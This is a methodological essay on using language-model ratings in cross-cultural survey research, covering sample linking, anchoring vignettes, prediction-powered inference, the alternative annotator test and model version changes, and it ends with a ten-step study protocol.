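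Zhao and colleagues come close to using a model as a cross-cultural baseline, since they measured how far each regional framing was from the neutral prompt. But they did this to test the baseline, and found that it was closer to some regions than to others. Atari and colleagues did the opposite, using human populations as reference points to locate a model. This is a sensible use of the same distances because the question is about the model.

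A researcher who wants a common origin for a chart could use the average of all the human samples. That average depends on which regions took part, but at least it consists of people's ratings.

### A link between samples that rated different items

Suppose people in region A rate streets in A at 6.0 on average, and people in region B rate streets in B at 5.0. Either the streets in A are better or the raters in A are more generous, and the ratings alone can't show which.

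The researcher asks a model to rate both sets, and it gives 7.0 to A's streets and 6.0 to B's. In both regions, people's average is one point below the model's. It is tempting to conclude that the two groups of raters have the same standards and that A's streets are better. To see what this assumes, write each average as a sum, where quality means the average that one fixed group of people would give the streets:

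people's average = quality of the streets + generosity of the raters

model's average = quality of the streets + error of the model

Subtracting the model's average removes the quality of the streets. The difference between the two regions is then

difference in generosity − difference in the model's errors

This equals the difference in generosity only if the model's error is the same for both sets of streets. If the model instead overrates A's streets by one point and is right about B's, all the streets have a quality of 6.0, and raters in B are one point stricter than those in A. The four averages are the same in either case.

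Two findings suggest that a model's errors may vary with what it is rating. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the average sentiment of the default descriptions was 0.949 for streets on Pacific islands but 0.798 for streets in Western Africa, and it isn't known how much of this difference comes from the streets and how much from the models. For attractiveness, where human ratings of the same faces exist, GPT's level offset was about 0.4 points larger for men than for women. If two regions had identical taste but one rated only men and the other only women, subtracting GPT's ratings would produce a gap of about 0.4 points between them.

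Test designers know a version of this problem as *differential item functioning*, or DIF. An exam question has DIF if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To compare groups that sat different exams, designers include some questions in both, but these anchor questions must be free of DIF. King and colleagues point out that relying on experts to identify such questions leaves open how the experts know. Likewise, a model used to link two sets of streets must work equally well for both. Checking this requires people who have rated both sets, and their ratings could link the sets without the model.

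A model can't replace an anchoring vignette, the short description that people rate on the same scale as their own situation. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, sums up the logic in a formula, where DIF is a person's way of using the scale and A is what the researcher wants to measure:

(DIF + A) − DIF = A

The rating a person gives their own street contains both DIF and A, while differences between people's ratings of a vignette should come only from DIF. The subtraction works because the same person, with the same habits, gives both ratings. According to the guide, the correction still helps if the person uses the scale somewhat differently for the two ratings, as long as that difference is smaller than the original bias.

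If the researcher subtracts a model's rating of the vignette instead, the adjustment reflects how the model uses the scale rather than how the person does. The model's rating is also the same for every region, so if people in region B mark everything a point lower than people in region A, they are still a point lower after the subtraction.

An outside standard can sometimes correct people's ratings, as vignettes do. King and colleagues gave people in China and Slovakia an eye test. The Slovak participants did better, but the Chinese participants rated their own eyesight more highly. Correcting those ratings with vignettes put the two groups in the same order as the test had. The eye test can serve as a standard because it measures eyesight. A model's rating of how safe a street looks is another appraisal, and there is no more reason to trust it than the appraisals it is meant to correct.

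A better way to link the regions' ratings is to have people in every region rate some of the same items. The vignette guide's optimistic guess is that four vignettes may be enough. Showing each one to only a quarter of the participants would add only about one question per participant. In studies that use pictures, the shared items can be pictures too. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* found in a cross-cultural experiment that people distinguished levels of health better with images than with text, and seemed to use the scale more consistently.

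The model's errors should be about equal for both sets if the researcher draws the sets at random from one pool of streets, because any kind of street that the model overrates will be about equally common in each. But the quality of the streets will then be about equal too, so the human averages are already comparable, and the model can only correct for chance differences between the sets.

### An aid to a small human sample

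Correcting for sampling error can still be useful. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a few human ratings with many model ratings without assuming the model's ratings are accurate.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average safety rating that people in region A would give to 1,000 street images, but can afford to have people rate only 100 of them, chosen at random. People's average rating for these 100 is 5.1. The model's average is 6.3 for the same 100 and 6.2 for all 1,000.

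Using the model alone would give 6.2, which is probably more than a point too high. Ignoring the model would give 5.1, which is a fair estimate but depends on which images the researcher happened to draw. Prediction-powered inference first measures the model's average error on the 100 images, 6.3 − 5.1 = 1.2, and then subtracts it from the model's average for all the images:

6.2 − 1.2 = 5.0

Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the *rectifier*. The result is slightly below 5.1 because the model rated the 100 images a little higher than the whole set, which suggests the sample included a few too many safe-looking streets.

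The rectifier removes a level offset completely, however large it is, so the model need not be accurate. What matters is that its errors are similar from one image to the next. The 95% confidence interval for people's ratings alone extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of people's ratings ÷ 100)

and the interval for the combined estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ 100 + variance of the model's ratings ÷ 1,000)

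The combined interval is narrower only if the model's errors vary clearly less than people's ratings do. The table assumes that the images' human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's ratings one of 1.2. The last column gives the number of images that people would have to rate to achieve the same precision without the model. (The formula treats the 100 images as separate from the 1,000, but the overlap makes little difference here.)

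| Correlation between model and people, across images | SD of the model's errors | Margin of error | Equivalent number of human-rated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model | | ±0.29 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | ±0.30 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | ±0.25 | 134 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | ±0.19 | 236 |

With a correlation of 0.8, using the model means the researcher needs human ratings of about 136 fewer images. With a correlation of 0.4, it makes the estimate slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) handles weak models by automatically choosing, from the data, how much weight to give the model's ratings. With a weight of zero, the method ignores the model and returns 5.1, and with a weight of one, it returns 5.0. At the best weight, even a correlation of 0.4 would narrow the interval in this example by about 8%.

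How much a model can reduce the number of human ratings needed depends on how well its scores correlate with human ratings within a region. Models that were poor at ordering societies by their everyday norms could therefore still save many ratings within any one society. Models would save hardly any ratings of how boring a street looks, because their default scores agreed only weakly with predicted human votes.

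The method also can't make up for too few raters. If the same 20 people rate all 100 images, and their general strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1.0, their average has a standard error of 0.22 points (1.0 ÷ √20), because another 20 people might be stricter. Neither formula includes this uncertainty, and rating more images with a model doesn't reduce it. The savings are real when each image goes to different people, or when there are many raters but their time is limited.

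Angelopoulos and colleagues assume in their basic method that items with and without human ratings come from the same population. For a cross-cultural study, this means that each region needs its own human sample. Suppose that people in region B give the same 100 images an average rating of 4.1. The model's error for region B is then 6.3 − 4.1 = 2.2, and the estimate is 6.2 − 2.2 = 4.0. If the researcher had no raters in region B and borrowed region A's rectifier, the estimate for B would be 5.0, the same as for A, whatever people in B thought.

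Adding a regional framing to the prompt would not solve this. If the model's answers show only half the real difference between regions, roughly as the four models' answers did for everyday norms, it might return 6.2 for region A and 5.7 for region B. Applying region A's rectifier to both gives 5.0 and 4.5, which still differ by only half the real amount.

Even with a sample from each region, a model's default judgements can more easily make the two regional averages more precise than the difference between them. When both regions rate the same 100 images, the researcher adjusts both averages by the same amount, from 5.1 to 5.0 and from 4.1 to 4.0, so the difference stays at 1.0 and is just as uncertain as before. The default judgements can make the difference more precise if each region rates its own random selection of images. When the regions rate the same images, the model would have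 to predict which ones they disagree about, and models have mostly been bad at that.

Finally, the model must not have learned from the ratings used to measure its errors. If a researcher puts 20 of the human ratings into the prompt as examples, or tries ten prompts and keeps the one that matches people best, the model's errors on those images will look smaller than they are elsewhere. The simple remedy is to set aside some human ratings and use them only to measure errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to train a model on the same small sample and still obtain valid intervals, which they found more precise than those obtained by setting part of the sample aside.

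### A substitute for a region's raters

The boldest use is to collect no ratings from people for most items, or for whole regions. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace human raters. It has five steps:

1. Have at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and have the model rate them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how far that person's rating is from the other people's, and how far the model's is.
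3. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. (Ties count towards both.)
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
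5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three people rate a street 50, 60 and 70, and the model rates it 58. The model's rating has a typical distance (the square root of the average squared difference) of 5.8 from the first two people's ratings, compared with 15.8 for the third person's rating, so the model wins on this item.

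Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended on what the model had to judge. For photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A model that passes when judging how safe streets look may therefore fail when judging how beautiful they look.

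Trying many models and prompts makes it easier to find one that passes. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which tested models as graders of students' answers in economics and medicine, at least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed (2,423 of 5,787). A researcher should choose the model and prompt before running the test, or check that the combination that passed also passes on new items.

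The test's main weakness for cross-cultural research is that it rewards closeness to an average. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the best possible model always gives the mean of the human ratings. Suppose the average rating of every street is 5.0 in region A and 4.0 in region B, and individual ratings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. A model that rates every street 4.5 in both regions is half a point from each average, which is closer than about 80% of individual ratings. With enough raters and items, the model would easily pass in both regions, and a study that used it would find no difference between the regions.

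The test also needs each person to rate many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which is typical of online studies, so the separate tests for each person had too little data to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three gets worse. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%.

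About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. They recommend the test only where agreement between people is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement on the offensive comments in D3CODE was too low for the test in every region.

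A model can pass the test with a mixed group of raters but fail with a subgroup. In one dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed when compared with all the raters pooled, but three of the four failed when compared with Latinx raters alone. A cross-cultural study should therefore run the test in each region, which takes at least three ratings of each item from that region. The researcher must then recruit the raters that the model was supposed to replace, so the model can replace them only on further items of the same kind.

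Supporters of simulated participants can reply that models do reproduce some cultural differences. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 filled in a short personality questionnaire as Americans and as South Koreans and reproduced the differences between the two countries on all five traits. However, its average ratings were too high, and its answers varied less than people's and were less consistent across related questions. The researchers chose these countries because earlier studies had found large differences between them. The model may have learned those differences from text describing them, which would not help it reproduce differences that nobody has measured yet.

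Another argument for simulation is that human samples are flawed too, since many consist of students and some participants answer carelessly. Researchers can describe these flaws and reduce them by recruiting other people, but they cannot know how large a model's error is for a region until someone compares its answers with those of people there. The countries that are hardest to survey, where a substitute would be most welcome, also have the fewest ratings to check a model against.

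Khan and colleagues tested whether a model checked on a few questions can be trusted on the rest. They found that a model's resemblance to a country on some cultural dimensions barely predicted its resemblance on others. They also tried to make models adopt particular cultural perspectives, but the answers were erratic and unlike people's, even with optimised prompts. Saakyan and colleagues likewise advise against replacing raters from different cultures with models, whether prompted or specially trained.

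A model can still replace people in a pilot study, where mistakes do little harm. It can show that a question is confusing or a scale is too short. In Baltimore, a model predicted which new questions would divide workers from the unemployed about as well as half of a human sample did. The published ratings should then come from people.

### When a model version is retired

Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may rate the same items higher or lower. In a rare direct comparison, Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's estimates of everyday norms were on average 0.32 points lower than GPT-5's. If one team compared its survey with GPT-5 and another compared its own with GPT-5.4, the second society would look 0.32 points more permissive than the first even if people in both had given identical ratings. That difference is about half the standard deviation between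 societies for a typical scenario. The estimates came from prompts that named a society, so the models' default ratings, given when no society is named, may have changed by more or less.

How much a change of model version matters depends on how the model is used. Later teams can keep using saved ratings of a fixed set of items as a yardstick after the model is gone, but they can't add new items to the set. A model no longer provides a valid link between two samples if a different version rated each set of items, because the change of version becomes part of the difference between the model's errors on the two sets. If a model passes the alternative annotator test as a substitute for human annotators, the result applies only to the version tested.

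Prediction-powered inference is the method least affected by a change of model version. If a new version rates every image 0.3 points higher, its averages become 6.6 for the 100 images and 6.5 for all 1,000. The model's error rises to 6.6 − 5.1 = 1.5, and the estimate is still 6.5 − 1.5 = 5.0. The researcher only has to use the same version for all the images.

If a model's weights are published, a researcher can keep running the same version. With a closed model, it helps to have the old and new versions rate the same items while both are available. Researchers can then use the average difference between the two sets of ratings to correct for the change of version on similar items, though the correction may not work for other kinds.

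### A protocol

The following protocol is for a study that compares how people in several regions rate the same kind of item and uses a model to reduce the work.

1. **Decide what the model is for.** If people in every region can rate all the items, compare their ratings directly and leave the model out. If they can't, use it as an aid.
2. **Recruit people in every region.** Balance the samples by age and gender. To assign people to a culture, Saakyan and colleagues prefer the country where they have lived longest, or where they were born, to the one where they live now.
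3. **Choose the items for human rating at random from the full pool.** Saakyan and colleagues suggest using a model to find items that may divide cultures, so that people can rate those first. Such items are not typical of the pool, so either keep them out of the estimate of the model's average error or weight them by their chance of selection.
4. **Give every region some items in common.** Choose anchors that cover the range from low to high, since anchors that resemble each other add little. Add vignettes if scale use is a concern, and follow the guide's advice to ask them after the main questions and in random order.
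5. **Fix the model, version and prompts before looking at the human ratings.** Register these choices. Use several wordings as well as several runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on choosing these numbers with generalizability theory, a method that estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source.
6. **Have one version of the model rate all the items within a short period.** Save the raw answers, and the weights if they are public.
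7. **Estimate each region's average with its own rectifier.** Report the estimate from people's ratings alone next to it. If the two differ by much more than their margins of error allow, look for a mistake in the selection of items before trusting either.
8. **Calculate the uncertainty over raters as well as items.** A multilevel model can do this.
9. **Before using the model for further items without human ratings, test it on differences between regions.** Set aside at least 100 items that people in every region have rated. Run the alternative annotator test, or the version for sparse ratings, in each region. Then compare the model's estimate of the gap between each pair of regions with the gap in the human ratings, both on average and item by item. A model that passes the annotator test but halves the gaps is unsuitable.
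10. **Repeat step 9 for every new version, region and kind of item.**
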